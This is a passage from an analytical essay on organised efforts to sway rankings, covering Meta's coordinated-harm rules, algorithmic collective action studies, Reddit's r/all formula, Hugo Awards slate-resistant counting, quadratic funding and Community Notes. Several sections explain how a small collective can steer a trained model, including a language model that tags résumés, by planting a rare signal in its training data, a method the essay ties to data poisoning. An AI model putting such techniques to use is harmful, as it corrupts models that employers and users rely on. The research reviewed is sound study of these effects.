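Meta has narrowed its rule on mass reporting. The rule used to prohibit anyone from misusing the reporting system to harass others. It now prohibits doing this with inauthentic accounts, Pages or groups, so it may not cover someone who files false reports from their own account. However, Meta's *Security* page describes mass reporting without this restriction, so the company may still act against real users.

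It is hard to tell how often Meta uses any of these powers. Its report on the last quarter of 2022 still announced takedowns for mass reporting (Meta, 2023). Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) covers five kinds of threat, but not brigading, mass reporting or violating networks. Meta does not publish every enforcement action in these reports, so the omission doesn't prove that it has stopped acting against them.

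### Who decides what is harmful?

Critics object that the standard is vague. Meta gives no numbers for how tightly organised a group must be or how many violations count as systematic. A senior security official at Facebook told the Wall Street Journal that acting against authentic people required great care: "It's very easy to get into a place where you're picking and choosing."

The Patriot Party case is the best evidence for that worry. Facebook did not have to disclose the restrictions, so users might never have known about them, and users had no right to appeal. Larry Glenn, the treasurer of one Patriot Party organisation, said colleagues had worked to take down rule-breaking posts after Facebook warned them, but the company removed their group anyway. Many on the right accused Facebook of censoring conservatives. Meta's published cases are more varied than this suggests, and include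 the Vietnamese network that targeted government critics. But Meta chooses which cases to publish, so the variety is only weak evidence of fairness.

Critics also questioned the action against Querdenken. *The big delete* (2021), an Associated Press report in the newspaper Dawn, describes an analysis by Reset, a British non-profit critical of social media companies. Reset found that Facebook had left many similar posts up, and that many of the comments it removed came from people arguing against Querdenken. The takedown came days before a German federal election, and Reset suspected that Facebook wanted to impress policymakers.

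The legal scholar Amélie Heldt raised a different problem in Verfassungsblog's *Facebook suspends accounts of German Covid-19-deniers* (2021). German law does not generally prohibit false information or conspiracy theories, so the removals had no legal basis beyond Facebook's own standards, and the category of coordinated social harm did not exist until Facebook used it. German courts sometimes require powerful private companies to take fundamental rights into account, so this could be a legal defect. Heldt was also uneasy about sanctioning people for belonging to a network, but accepted that the movement had already broken existing rules and thought the small number of suspensions made the measure look fairly proportionate.

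Facebook replied that it had targeted people who worked together to break its rules repeatedly, and had not banned Querdenken's views. This is a reasonable answer for the 150 or so accounts, Pages and groups. It doesn't cover the earlier demotion of Querdenken posts, because the company said the movement as a whole was not chronically violating its rules.

Accepting the reply also means giving up part of the original case for a harm test. If Meta acts only against networks that repeatedly break content rules, it will miss a campaign whose posts are all permissible but do harm through their number. Without that requirement, Meta has to decide for itself which movements are dangerous. The brigading rule partly avoids this dilemma because it protects an identifiable person.

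### What would a ranking system calculate?

Most fan campaigns break no content rule. A system that looked for coordinated social harm would count no violations among 400 fans at a streaming party and would leave their song's ranking unchanged. Testing for the combination of signals that worried the Stop the Steal task force would give the same result, because the fans might recruit quickly but there would be no hate or incitement.

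The brigading grid can work without a violation, but it needs a target. If the 400 fans all post on a record company's page to ask for a tour, they score low on everything except coordination. If they descend on a critic who disliked the album, the score rises. Both results seem sensible, but both cases involve comments. The streaming party isn't aimed at anybody, unlike a review-bombing campaign, in which people organise to lower something's rating.

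The nearest thing to a victim is a musician whose song falls down the chart. Suppose the party lifts the fans' song from 14th place to 9th. Five other songs each drop one place, and one of them leaves the top ten. The same thing would happen if the song had climbed because a radio station started playing it, so counting displacement alone as harm would make every hit harmful.

The system would therefore have to compare the chart with the one that would have existed without the campaign:

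harm = loss under the actual ranking − loss under the ranking without the campaign

Both terms are hard to calculate. The 400 fans played the song 12,000 times. If each of them would have played it 5 times anyway, the campaign added 10,000 plays, but if they would have played it 20 times anyway, it added only 4,000. The chart company has no record of how often they would have played it without the campaign.

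A test based on harm would also have to define "loss". The displaced musician may lose some exposure, while a listener who discovers the song through the chart and likes it gains something. Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar could measure the value of swapped likes against a clear purpose, because advertisers pay to reach people with particular interests. A chart meant to report both consumption and popularity has no single purpose.

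Some Facebook employees wanted to avoid judging individual movements. Kang-Xing Jin, an executive at the company, argued for slowing viral spread across the whole platform, according to the Journal investigation on Fox Business. Internal research had found that content was more likely to be toxic as chains of sharing grew longer and faster. John Hegeman, who oversaw recommendations in the News Feed, objected that most viral content was fine and that people would visit less often if they saw fewer reshared posts. Slowing all viral content would treat every political side alike, but it would also slow a fan club's promotion of a new single as much as a movement like Stop the Steal, even if no one had shown that the fan club caused any harm.

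## The view that organising to influence a ranking is legitimate

Political parties drive their supporters to the polling station, and nobody discounts those votes. Some people see fans' streaming parties in much the same way. They may still object to fake accounts and harassment, but they don't accept that real people's actions should count for less because they planned them together.

### The case for organising

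The argument starts from the fact that rankings already favour whatever is popular. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) tested a playlist recommender from the streaming service Deezer and found that 10 per cent of artists received 80 per cent of the recommendations. Songs that were common in people's playlists got more than their share, while many rare songs got none. A new artist therefore needs recommendations to find listeners, but has trouble getting them until she has listeners. If her fans do nothing, the ranking will still favour the artists who had a head start.

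Users also have few other ways to change a ranking. They can't edit the model, and *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) points out that one person supplies too small a fraction of the data to have a lasting effect. More than 28,000 artists have signed the "Justice at Spotify" campaign, but a petition works only if the company agrees to act on it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) presents coordinated behaviour as an indirect way to steer a recommender that can "counter power imbalances". This idea is part of wider research on "data leverage", which *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) describes as treating the data users contribute as a strategic tool. Users can withhold their data in a "data strike" or change it together, which researchers call algorithmic collective action.

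Finally, organising may show how much people care, since it takes time and effort. A count of listeners misses this because it gives a devoted fan the same weight as someone who half-hears a song in a café. On this argument, the 400 fans who played a song 30 times each showed a strength of feeling that the people behind 10,000 casual plays did not. Democracies similarly let citizens who feel strongly canvass, donate and march, though each has only one vote.

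### How a small group can steer a model

Hardt and colleagues worked out how large a group has to be. They imagine a company that trains a classifier, which is a model that assigns labels to items. It might label some videos "high quality" and promote them. A group of video makers wants the label, so its members agree to add the same invisible watermark to their videos. The model has these parts:

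- α is the collective's share of the population.
- P₀ is the distribution of the data before anyone organises, and P* is the distribution of the data that members supply afterwards. The company trains on the mixture P = αP* + (1 − α)P₀.
- The strategy is a rule for changing the data. Each member takes a data point x, adds a signal to it to get g(x), and attaches the target label y*.
- S(α) is the success rate, meaning the probability that the trained classifier assigns y* to a randomly chosen data point once someone has added the signal to it.
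- ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the share of the original data that already carries the signal.

If the company's classifier is the best possible one for the data it receives, then, as *Performative Prediction* (2023) states the result,

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × ξ

The subtracted term is the number of outsiders whose data carry the signal, divided by the number of members. If 1,000 people in a population of a million join and about 100 outsiders happen to use the same watermark, the collective succeeds at least 90 per cent of the time, because its members supplied most of the watermarked examples the classifier learned from. If 10,000 outsiders use the watermark, the bound falls below zero and guarantees nothing. A small group can therefore succeed if it picks a signal that hardly anyone else uses.

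Hardt and colleagues tested this on nearly 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform, using a language model trained to tag each résumé with up to ten IT skills. The "members" inserted an unusual dash every 20 words in their own résumés and changed the skill label to one they had chosen. The model then reliably gave that label to résumés containing the dash, even when members supplied fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training examples.

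Real users often can't change the labels. When members could only insert the dash, they needed about 10 per cent of the résumés that already had the target label, and they still could not reliably make that label the model's top prediction. However, *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) reports a result implying that larger platforms may be more vulnerable.

### Promoting a song by choosing where to put it

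Baumann and Mendler-Dünner applied the idea to a model that Deezer had deployed to all its users. The model takes the first few songs of a playlist and recommends what should come next. They trained a public version on 980,000 playlists that American Spotify users had made between 2010 and 2017, and kept another 20,000 for validation and testing.

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner simulated the fans by treating each playlist as one user and choosing 10 to 20,000 of them at random to form the collective. Each member inserted the same new song once in their playlist and changed nothing else, so the playlist remained pleasant to listen to.

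Where the fans placed the song in their playlists mattered a great deal. The model recommends a fixed number of songs for each playlist, and a song that narrowly misses the cut-off isn't recommended at all. A small group that inserts its song at random spreads its influence too thinly to reach the cut-off anywhere. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner tried two ways of concentrating that influence. In one, each fan puts the new song straight after the rarest song in their playlist. Nearly half the tracks in the data appear only once, so a single placement can outweigh everything else the model has learned about what follows that track. In the other, the fans pool their playlists, find the song they most often have in common and put the new song just before it.

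They measured success as "amplification", the share of test playlists for which the model recommends the song divided by the share of training playlists in the collective. A score of 1 means the model recommends the song in proportion to its presence in the data. The last column below is the score for placement after a rare song multiplied by the size of the collective.

| Collective's share of playlists | Amplification, random position | Amplification, after the rarest song | Share of playlists for which the model recommends the song |
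|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0 | 22.8 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 3.4 | 16.4 | 1.6% |
| 0.2% | 4.3 | 10.7 | 2.1% |

Amplification peaked at 25 times a song's proportional share of recommendations, which was 40 times what an average song with equally few appearances received (about 0.6 times its share). According to the paper's summary, collectives with less than 0.01 per cent of the training data achieved this result, and the introduction refers to groups of as few as 60 playlists. But in the detailed results, the peak occurs at 0.025 per cent, or about 245 playlists.

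These multiples are large partly because the starting point is low. With 60 playlists and an amplification of 25, the model would recommend the song for about 0.15 per cent of playlists. A larger group gains less per member but more in total. When 2 per cent of playlists placed the song before popular tracks, the amplification was about 10, so the model recommended it for roughly a fifth of all playlists.

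Fans who want to place a song after a rare track need to know which tracks are rare. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner copied 2024 stream counts from Spotify's website and used them as a rough guide to rarity, although the playlists were at least seven years old. A collective with 1 per cent of the playlists still achieved over 85 per cent of the amplification it would have had with perfect information.

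Every recommendation of the new song displaces another song. The displaced songs came from all levels of popularity, and no particular artist seemed to suffer disproportionately. For collectives with more than 3 per cent of the playlists, fewer than 15 per cent of the songs replaced by the new one suited the playlist. Members' own recommendations did not get worse.

This is good evidence that one group can use the method without doing much damage, but not that listeners benefit. The researchers hid part of the test playlist from the model and counted a recommendation as suitable if the song appeared in the hidden part. A brand-new song could not appear there, so the experiment could not measure whether anyone outside the group would enjoy it.

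The method also makes the data slightly misleading, even though the fans do like the song. They put it after a rare track because the track is rare, but the model treats the placement as evidence that the two songs go together.

### Boosting books for other readers

Some people organise on behalf of others. On BookTok, the community of readers on TikTok, users noticed that the app seemed to under-promote books by marginalised authors, so they engaged more with those authors' content. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) study when such movements work. Of the 100 users of recommendation platforms they surveyed, 32 had engaged with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds.

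The model is a game between users and a platform. Users choose how to rate each item, and the platform then recommends one item to each user. The platform can't learn everyone's tastes in full, so it finds the main patterns in the ratings and ignores any pattern whose weight is below a cut-off. (The ratings form a matrix, the weights are its singular values, and the platform keeps a low-rank approximation.) If a small group has unusual tastes, its pattern may fall below the cut-off, and its members then get popular items they don't want.

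Suppose 100 mainstream readers rate a bestseller 5, four niche readers rate an obscure novel 5, and neither group has any interest in the other's book. The two rating patterns have weights of 50 and 10. The platform ignores patterns with weights below 12, so it recommends the bestseller to everybody. Then 64 of the mainstream readers rate the novel 3, although they don't care for it. The weights become about 54 and 16, so the platform keeps both patterns. It now recommends the novel to the niche readers, and still recommends the bestseller to the mainstream readers because they rated it higher.

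Fedorova and colleagues prove that this can work more generally. The false rating has to be high enough to lift the pattern over the cut-off, but lower than any mainstream reader's rating of their favourite item. If it is too high, the platform may misclassify the helpers as niche readers and start recommending the novel to them. When the conditions hold, the readers the helpers chose are better off and nobody is worse off. Minority readers with other tastes gain nothing and continue to get recommendations they don't like.

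The platform also benefits if it wants accurate recommendations, because more users get what they want. It benefits too if it wants engagement, measured in the model as the sum of all ratings. In the example above, the false ratings add 192 to that sum. But advertisers may lose, because they would be paying for interest that the readers don't have, much as they did when Instagram users swapped likes. Fedorova and colleagues accept that collective action could harm a platform with different aims.

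They then ran an experiment with data from Goodreads, a website where readers record and rate books. They trained a small language model on the histories of 85,238 users. Given four young-adult books from 2015, the model had to pick the two that a user had really put on their shelf. For the organised versions, the researchers altered the data of 80 per cent of the users who favoured bestsellers. They added to each user's shelf a book by one of ten little-known authors, along with earlier books by one, three or seven of the ten.

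The test used readers who had actually shelved one of the ten authors' 2015 books, with popular authors' books as the alternatives. Without the campaign, the model recommended the little-known book in 47 of 149 cases (32 per cent). Guessing would have given 50 per cent, so the bias towards popular authors was strong. With the mildest version of the campaign, the figure rose to 145 of 149. Adding more of the authors' earlier books did not improve the result further. Across all test users, the share of answers that were at least partly right fell by no more than 0.2 per cent.

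The improvement is striking but hard to interpret. These 149 cases include only readers who wanted the books, so a model that recommended them to everybody would also have scored close to 100 per cent. This would probably not show up in the overall accuracy figure, because the ten authors' books would seldom appear among the wrong options for other readers. A real movement also could not expect anywhere near 80 per cent of mainstream readers to take part. Fedorova and colleagues think that smaller groups would succeed too, but the cost of retraining the models limited what they could test.

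### Does organising show how much people care?

Hardt and colleagues offer a simple model of the decision to join a collective, based on the work of the economist Mancur Olson. Joining costs c. A member gets a benefit of S(α), while someone who stays out still gets a fraction γ of it. Joining is worthwhile if

S(α) − c > γS(α)

This assumes that everyone values success equally. To represent strength of feeling, let v be how much a particular person cares, and multiply both benefits by it. That person joins if

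v > c / ((1 − γ)S(α))

So joining does show that v is above a threshold, but the threshold varies. A student with a free weekend gives up less by joining than a nurse working double shifts, so he may join while she stays out, even if she loves the band more. The threshold also falls as the campaign becomes more likely to succeed, so people who join a large, successful campaign may care less than those who started it.

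Fans who don't take part lose very little, because they enjoy an artist's success almost as much as the fans who worked for it. This makes γ close to 1 and the threshold high. With a cost of 1 and a success rate of 0.5, the threshold is 4 if those who don't take part get half the benefit and 20 if they get 90 per cent of it. Many people who care a good deal will therefore do nothing, so we can't conclude from their inaction that they are indifferent.

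The playlist study raises a more serious problem. A collective with 0.02 per cent of the playlists had no real effect when it placed the song at random, but achieved an amplification of 22.8 when it placed the song after rare tracks. Each member inserted the song once in both cases, so the difference came entirely from where they placed it. A recommender that gave more weight to people who cared more would have treated both cases alike.

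Another reason BookTok fits the argument badly is that readers who boost a marginalised author may care deeply about fairness without being keen on the book itself. A recommender that counted their activity as enthusiasm for the book would be wrong about their tastes, although other readers might benefit from the mistake.

### The same technique serves any cause

The bound does not depend on the collective's aims, and a watermark works equally well for folk singers and for a hate group. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that popular artists could use their method to gain even more exposure, and that someone who controls many playlists could use it alone.

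Defenders can answer that hate groups can also use leaflets, petitions and votes. A platform can still remove a hate group's content for breaking its rules without restricting the methods everyone else uses. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025) also object to security researchers calling anyone who tries to influence a model an "attacker". The word implies that the system deserves defending, when it may be biased or serve its users poorly.

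Hardt and colleagues similarly call their approach "decidedly not adversarial", because the members are legitimately pursuing interests that differ from the company's. They add that the mathematics is closely related to data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data. Their experiment shows why the members' interests alone aren't enough to distinguish the approach from an attack. They counted a success whenever the model gave the chosen skill to a résumé with the dash, even if the applicant lacked that skill. An employer who relied on those tags could hire the wrong person.

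Neutrality also creates a problem within the view. One argument for organising is that it corrects a bias towards the popular, which justifies campaigns for unknown singers and neglected novelists but not for a global star. Another is that people are free to act together. This gives the star's fans the same right as anyone else, but no reason to expect their efforts to make the ranking fairer. In the playlist study, small groups got more recommendations per member but large groups got more overall, and a star can recruit a much larger group than an unknown singer can.

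### What happens when groups compete

Karan and colleagues used MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, to test whether rival campaigns would balance one another. They formed two groups of 10, 20 or 50 users around clusters of people whose tastes were as far apart as possible. Each group chose ten films its members rated highly. A promoting group gave its films the top rating of 5, and a demoting group gave its films a 1, though real critics would presumably attack films they disliked. The researchers retrained the recommender and measured how often the chosen films appeared in users' top tens, repeating the process 100 times.

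When both groups promoted films, each did better than it would have alone. Two demoting groups also helped each other. But when one group promoted and the other demoted, each made the other less effective, even though they had chosen their films separately and had very different tastes. A group's size mattered more than how similar its members were.

Groups can also clash by accident. Karan and colleagues repeated the résumé experiment with two collectives that used different special characters and wanted different labels. Each succeeded almost every time when it acted alone, but success could fall to nearly 25 per cent when both acted at once. This was probably because the language model's software treated the two characters as identical, which neither group could easily have foreseen. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025), a theoretical paper, likewise finds that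 results depend on the groups' sizes and how closely their aims align.

Rival campaigns therefore do not reliably cancel each other out. When they do, the ranking returns to roughly where it began and the campaigners have wasted their effort. If two groups both succeed in promoting their films, they take top-ten places from other films. Those films may have admirers who never organised, perhaps because they were busy or did not know that anyone was campaigning.

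A defender might argue that, as in an election, people who don't take part can't complain about the result. The comparison supports the right to organise, but it doesn't support giving organised people more weight than their numbers. A party that drives 200 supporters to the polls gains 200 votes, whereas the small collectives in the playlist study got more than 20 times their proportional share of recommendations. A platform could leave fans free to campaign but limit how much a group gains by acting together.

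## The view that the counting rule should change

Reddit changed its ranking formula in June 2016, after posts from one community had filled r/all, the page that lists popular posts from across the site. Under the new formula, any community's posts counted for less once several of them were already on the page. Reddit did not try to establish whether members of the community that had filled the page had organised or what they wanted.

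People who hold this view want the counting rule to give less weight to the extra support of a bloc, a set of users who give the same items the same support. Such a rule is hard to find because it must recognise a bloc without penalising people who simply have similar tastes.

### Demoting a community that appears too often

The trouble began after the mass shooting at a nightclub in Orlando. The Society Pages' *meet the new algorithm same as the old algorithm* (2016) describes how moderators of Reddit's main news forum deleted many posts about the attack. Posts from r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, filled the gap on r/all. Its members already had practice. ATTN:'s *Reddit Attempts to Stop the Trump Meme Brigade* (2016) reports that they had at times dominated the site by voting up their own content. They also had some luck, because an automated filter made some of the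 worst deletions in the news forum, according to Internet Monitor's *Week in Review* (2016).

Reddit's new formula ranks a community's posts lower the more often that community appears on r/all. Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, said the company had been working on the formula for a while and brought it forward. To take an invented example, suppose Reddit multiplies the score of a community's second post by 0.8 and that of its third by 0.64. Three posts that would have scored 100, 95 and 90 now score 100, 76 and 57.6, so another community's post with a score of 60 ranks above the third.

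The page's sorting broke down that October, and posts from r/The_Donald flooded it again. The Next Web (2016) reported that a Reddit employee attributed this to how actively the forum's members voted. This suggests that the formula had been holding the forum back, although the fault may have disabled other parts of the ranking too.

The change also had side effects. Users complained that r/all now refreshed too slowly and contained a lot of pornography. When the writer at The Society Pages sorted the top 100 posts by subject, 12 were pornographic and only three were news. There was no count from before the change for comparison, but the proposed explanation is convincing. Reddit has so many pornographic forums that no single one appears often enough for the formula to demote it. But most news comes from a few large forums, and the formula holds back their later posts even when they cover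 unrelated events.

### Making a slate's works share its votes

The Hugo Awards for science fiction had a similar problem in 2015. Members of Worldcon, an annual convention, nominate up to five works in each category and later vote on the finalists. At the time, the five works with the most nominations became the finalists. Two activist groups, the Sad Puppies and the Rabid Puppies, published overlapping lists of works, or slates, and asked their followers to nominate them. The followers were a minority, but works from the slates took all five places initially offered in seven of the 17 categories.

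Quinn and Schneier (2016), in *A Proportional Voting System for Awards Nominations Resistant to Voting Blocs*, explain that most members scatter their nominations over many works, so a minority who all name the same five can beat everyone else. Many members were angry, and in the final vote they chose "No Award" in five categories, as many times as in the previous half-century or more combined.

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, had started an online discussion about how to change the count, and Jameson Quinn, a statistician, combined the ideas into a new rule. Supporters called it E Pluribus Hugo, "out of many, a Hugo". It does not ban slates or disqualify works that appear on them. The Hugo Awards' *Understanding the Nominations Tallying* gives the steps:

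1. Each ballot is worth one point, which the count divides equally among the works on it that are still in the running.
2. The count finds the two works with the fewest points.
3. Of those two, it eliminates the one that fewer ballots named.
4. It divides the points again among the remaining works and repeats the process until six are left.

Suppose a category has five places and 40 voters. Ten voters follow a slate and name the same five works. The other 30 name one work each, with nine choosing P, eight Q, seven R and six S. Under the old count, every slate work has ten nominations and no other work has more than nine, so a quarter of the voters fill all five places.

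Under the new count, each slate work starts with only 10 × 1/5 = 2 points.

| Round | Slate works remaining | Points for each | Points for S, the weakest other work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 6 | One slate work goes out |
| 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 6 | One slate work goes out |
| 3 | 3 | 3.3 | 6 | One slate work goes out |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 6 | One slate work goes out |
| End | 1 | 10 | 6 | P, Q, R, S and one slate work are finalists |

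The slate works keep eliminating one another until there is one left, which has all ten points. (This example breaks ties by lot, as Quinn and Schneier do in their analysis. The official rules remove works that are exactly tied all at once, provided enough others remain.)

If S had only four supporters, it would have 4 points in the fourth round, against 5 for each of the two remaining slate works. The count would then compare nominations, and S would lose by four to ten, giving the slate two places.

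Quinn and Schneier included the comparison of nominations so that voters would not feel they had to name only their favourite. If points alone decided the result, every extra work on a ballot would weaken the others. With this comparison, a voter can add a second work without taking a nomination away from the first.

### What happened to the slates

Quinn and Schneier added imaginary slate voters to the real 2014 ballots to test the rule. A perfectly disciplined slate needed 19 per cent of the voters to take all five places under the old count and 54 per cent under the new one. They also proved that a bloc whose tastes do not overlap with other voters' can gain at most one extra place by dividing its votes.

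The rule did less well in the recount of the 2015 ballots. The slates would have won ten fewer places across the categories analysed, and every category would have had at least one finalist from outside the slates. But the slates would still have taken four of the five places in Best Novelette, although only 29 per cent of voters had named mostly slate works. Only 24 per cent of the other voters had named any of the five most popular non-slate works, so about 300 slate supporters were competing with about 180 people who had voted for alternatives with a realistic chance. The rule stops a minority from multiplying the effect of its votes, but that minority can still win most of the places if the majority spreads its votes too widely.

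The new rule took effect in 2017. File 770's *Will E Pluribus Hugo Survive Re-Ratification?* (2022) compares the results for Vox Day, who ran the Rabid Puppies slate. In 2016, under the old count, 61 of his choices became finalists. In 2017 he proposed only 22 works, mostly one in each category. Sixteen had enough support to qualify, but five were ineligible, which left 11.

File 770 says that the rule caused this change of strategy and that Vox Day said so himself. In *The 2017 WSFS Business Meeting*, Nicholas Whyte (2017), who administered that year's awards, thought that other factors must have contributed besides the new count. One may have been a second reform that started the same year. It raised the number of finalists to six but still let each voter nominate only five works, so a single list could no longer fill a category.

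Whyte's calculations show why a full slate had become unattractive. In the 2015 Best Novella category, 125 disciplined voters could have taken all five places under the old count. Under the new one, a slate would have needed 84 votes for one place, 191 for two, 310 for three and 621 for all five.

The rule also makes it comparatively easy for a group to get a single work onto the ballot. Most finalists share some of their supporters with other finalists, so their final points typically equal 60 to 65 per cent of their nominations. A work whose supporters name nothing else gets a full point from each of them. The 2017 slate took advantage of this. Whyte welcomed this effect of the rule because fans of an obscure area of science fiction could now get a favourite onto the ballot, and everyone else could still vote against it in the final round.

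Some members disliked how hard the count was to follow. One commenter on File 770, who had administered the awards four times, cited this as a reason for giving up the job. Others replied that anyone can inspect the software. Worldcon's business meeting voted 59 to 26 in 2022 to keep the rule (Standlee, 2022, *2022 WSFS Business Meeting Summary*).

### Discounting people who give alike

E Pluribus Hugo divides a fixed vote, so it doesn't need to know which voters belong together. Another approach is to look at what each pair of supporters has in common and reduce the value of their joint support. This idea comes from quadratic funding, a method of distributing grants. The public donates to projects and a sponsor tops up the donations, using a formula that favours projects with many donors. A project receives, in total,

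F = (Σ √cᵢ)²

where cᵢ is the donation from person i. If 100 people give $1 each, the project gets $10,000, of which $9,900 is subsidy. If one person gives $100, it gets $100 and no subsidy. In practice the sponsor scales the subsidies to fit its budget.

The formula assumes that donors decide independently, so organised donors are a serious problem. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018), the paper that introduced the method, calls collusion "perhaps the greatest challenge" because deterring it conflicts with building a community. Two people who each gave $1,000 to a sham project they control would qualify for a $2,000 subsidy and could take their donations back.

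Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a solution. Buterin, in *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, first rewrites the subsidy as a sum over pairs of donors, with each pair contributing 2√(cᵢcⱼ). The new formula multiplies each pair's contribution by a discount:

kᵢⱼ = M / (M + Σₚ √(cᵢₚcⱼₚ))

Here cᵢₚ is what person i gives to project p, and the sum over every project measures how much the two people's giving overlaps. The organisers choose M, an amount of money. If two people never support the same project, the sum is zero and the discount has no effect. The more they give to the same projects, the closer kᵢⱼ gets to zero.

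With M set at $10, two people who each give $10 to the same project, and have no other project in common, earn it a subsidy of $10 instead of $20. The conspirators with $1,000 each together get $19.80 instead of $2,000. A pair can never extract more than 2M, or $20, however much they put in.

That limit is much less effective against a crowd. If 400 fans give $1 each to one project, they form 79,800 pairs, but each pair overlaps by only $1. The discount reduces the project's subsidy by 9 per cent, from $159,600 to about $145,100. A smaller M would reduce it further, but would also penalise everyone else who happened to support the same project.

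One objection raised in the online discussion of Buterin's proposal also applies to rankings. People who care strongly about climate change may always fund the same environmental projects without ever having met, yet the formula treats them as coordinated. Buterin accepted that it "discriminates against genuinely strong preferences" more than the original formula does, but he argued that this is often desirable because close-knit groups already have ways to organise and need a subsidy less. That argument is reasonable for families and clubs, but it doesn't apply to strangers who merely agree.

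Another participant pointed out that two conspirators could avoid the discount by running separate publicity campaigns to persuade unconnected people to support different sham projects. Buterin agreed, and thought it was probably impossible to distinguish a project that benefits its supporters from one that has tricked them into believing it does.

### From pairs to groups

Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software and other public goods, later tried a version based on groups. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) describes the formula, which compares every pair of groups. It adds up the donations to a project from people in the first group but not the second, does the same for people in the second but not the first, and multiplies the two totals. The square root of the result goes towards the project's subsidy.

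Suppose there are two groups with no members in common, and 100 people give a project $1 each. If all 100 belong to one group, the formula gives √(100 × 0) = 0. If 99 belong to one group and 1 to the other, it gives about 10. An even split gives 50. The project raises $100 from 100 people in all three cases, but its subsidy depends on how the donors are split between the groups.

Gitcoin knew little about its donors, so it treated the supporters of each project as a group. A person who gave to four projects belonged to four groups, with a weight in each that depended on how much they gave. Someone who gives to only one project adds nothing to its subsidy, because all of a project's donors belong to that project's group and can differ only in what else they support. E Pluribus Hugo has the opposite effect, since a voter who names a single work gives it a full point.

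Of the 38 funding rounds after Gitcoin introduced the formula, 32 used it, either alone or blended with the original. Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteers who had managed rounds. Six had complained that the original method favoured the most popular projects, several calling it a "popularity contest", and all eight thought the new one distributed money better. But the interviewers had designed the new formula themselves and had no separate measure of which projects deserved the money.

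One manager described a real case of the climate problem. Donors had seen the same projects deliver good work and had independently reached the same conclusion about them, but the formula penalised them for agreeing. Half of the managers also worried that people had less reason to take part. The original formula gave projects an incentive to recruit as many donors as possible, which brought new people to the platform. A streaming service might have the same worry, because a fan campaign that distorts its charts also brings in listeners.

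### Ranking by agreement across a divide

Bridging also looks for support from different groups, but its supporters were concerned that society is becoming more divided. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, define bridging systems as ones that increase understanding and trust across divides, including meetings with human facilitators as well as social media feeds. They see feeds as a way of allocating attention, which people will compete for in whatever way the ranking rewards.

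The Ash Center's *Bridging-Based Ranking* applies this to platforms such as Facebook and YouTube. Ranking by engagement tends to reward people for being divisive, including politicians and journalists. The report's hypothetical example is a Facebook that instead rewards posts that lead to positive interactions across diverse audiences. A post with 1,000 likes from one party's supporters might then rank below a post with 300 likes from each of two parties. According to the report, showing posts in time order would not achieve this because it rewards whoever posts most.

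Resistance to blocs is a useful side effect. An organiser who recruits another 1,000 people from the same party gains little, even if they are all real and sincere.

The best-known bridging system is Community Notes on X, in which volunteers write short notes to add context to misleading posts and other volunteers rate them. The early pilot required 84 per cent of ratings to be "helpful". Baxter, Coleman and colleagues say in *The Making of Community Notes* that they wanted something harder to manipulate, particularly because they planned to publish the data and the code. They tested several types of algorithm before choosing one that looks for agreement between people who have disagreed in the past. It infers each rater's viewpoint from their previous ratings rather than asking about their politics.

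Agreement across a divide is especially valuable for corrections. Peng and Grimmelmann (2024), in *Rescuing Counterspeech*, consider a false claim that group A tends to believe and group B does not. If only A likes a note on the claim, the note probably supports it. If only B likes the note, it may be accurate, but it won't persuade the people who need it. A note that both groups like is probably accurate and persuasive. The main drawback they find is that a note may need so many ratings that it appears only after the claim has spread.

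### How the Community Notes model works

The model uses matrix factorisation, a technique that streaming services have used to predict how a viewer will rate a film. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the version that X uses. A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The model predicts user u's rating of note n as

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

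- μ is the overall average.
- i_u is how generous the user is compared with other raters.
- i_n is how helpful the note is once the model has accounted for everything else.
- f_u is the user's viewpoint, and f_n is the viewpoint the note appeals to. X represents each by a single number, so two people on opposite sides have values of f_u with opposite signs.

The software chooses the values that bring its predictions closest to the real ratings, while penalising large values (regularisation). X shows a note to the public only if i_n passes a threshold, typically 0.40.

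If a note appeals to one side, the term f_u·f_n is positive for raters on that side and negative for raters on the other. This term therefore accounts for their disagreement, and i_n includes only the support that viewpoint can't explain.

A simplified example shows the effect. Ignore μ, i_u and regularisation, and suppose that the model has already placed every rater at either +0.5 or −0.5. A note has 40 "helpful" ratings from raters at +0.5 and 10 "not helpful" ratings from raters at −0.5. The model can match all of them exactly by solving two equations:

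i_n + 0.5f_n = 1

i_n − 0.5f_n = 0

The solution is i_n = 0.50 and f_n = 1. An organiser now finds another 400 people to rate the note "helpful".

| Ratings | Mean rating | i_n |
|---|---|---|
| The original 50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| With 400 more supporters, all at +0.5 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| With 400 more supporters, 200 on each side | 0.98 | 0.98 |

If all 400 are at +0.5, their ratings only repeat the first equation, so i_n does not change. The pilot's 84 per cent rule would have rejected the note at first, when 80 per cent of its ratings were "helpful", and accepted it after the 400 joined.

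If the 400 are split evenly, 200 of the 210 raters at −0.5 now find the note helpful. Their average rises from 0 to 0.95, and i_n becomes the midpoint between 1 and 0.95, which is about 0.98. In this example i_n is always the midpoint of the two sides' averages, however many people are on each side. (These values can't be compared with the real threshold of 0.40, because leaving out μ puts the general level of ratings into i_n.)

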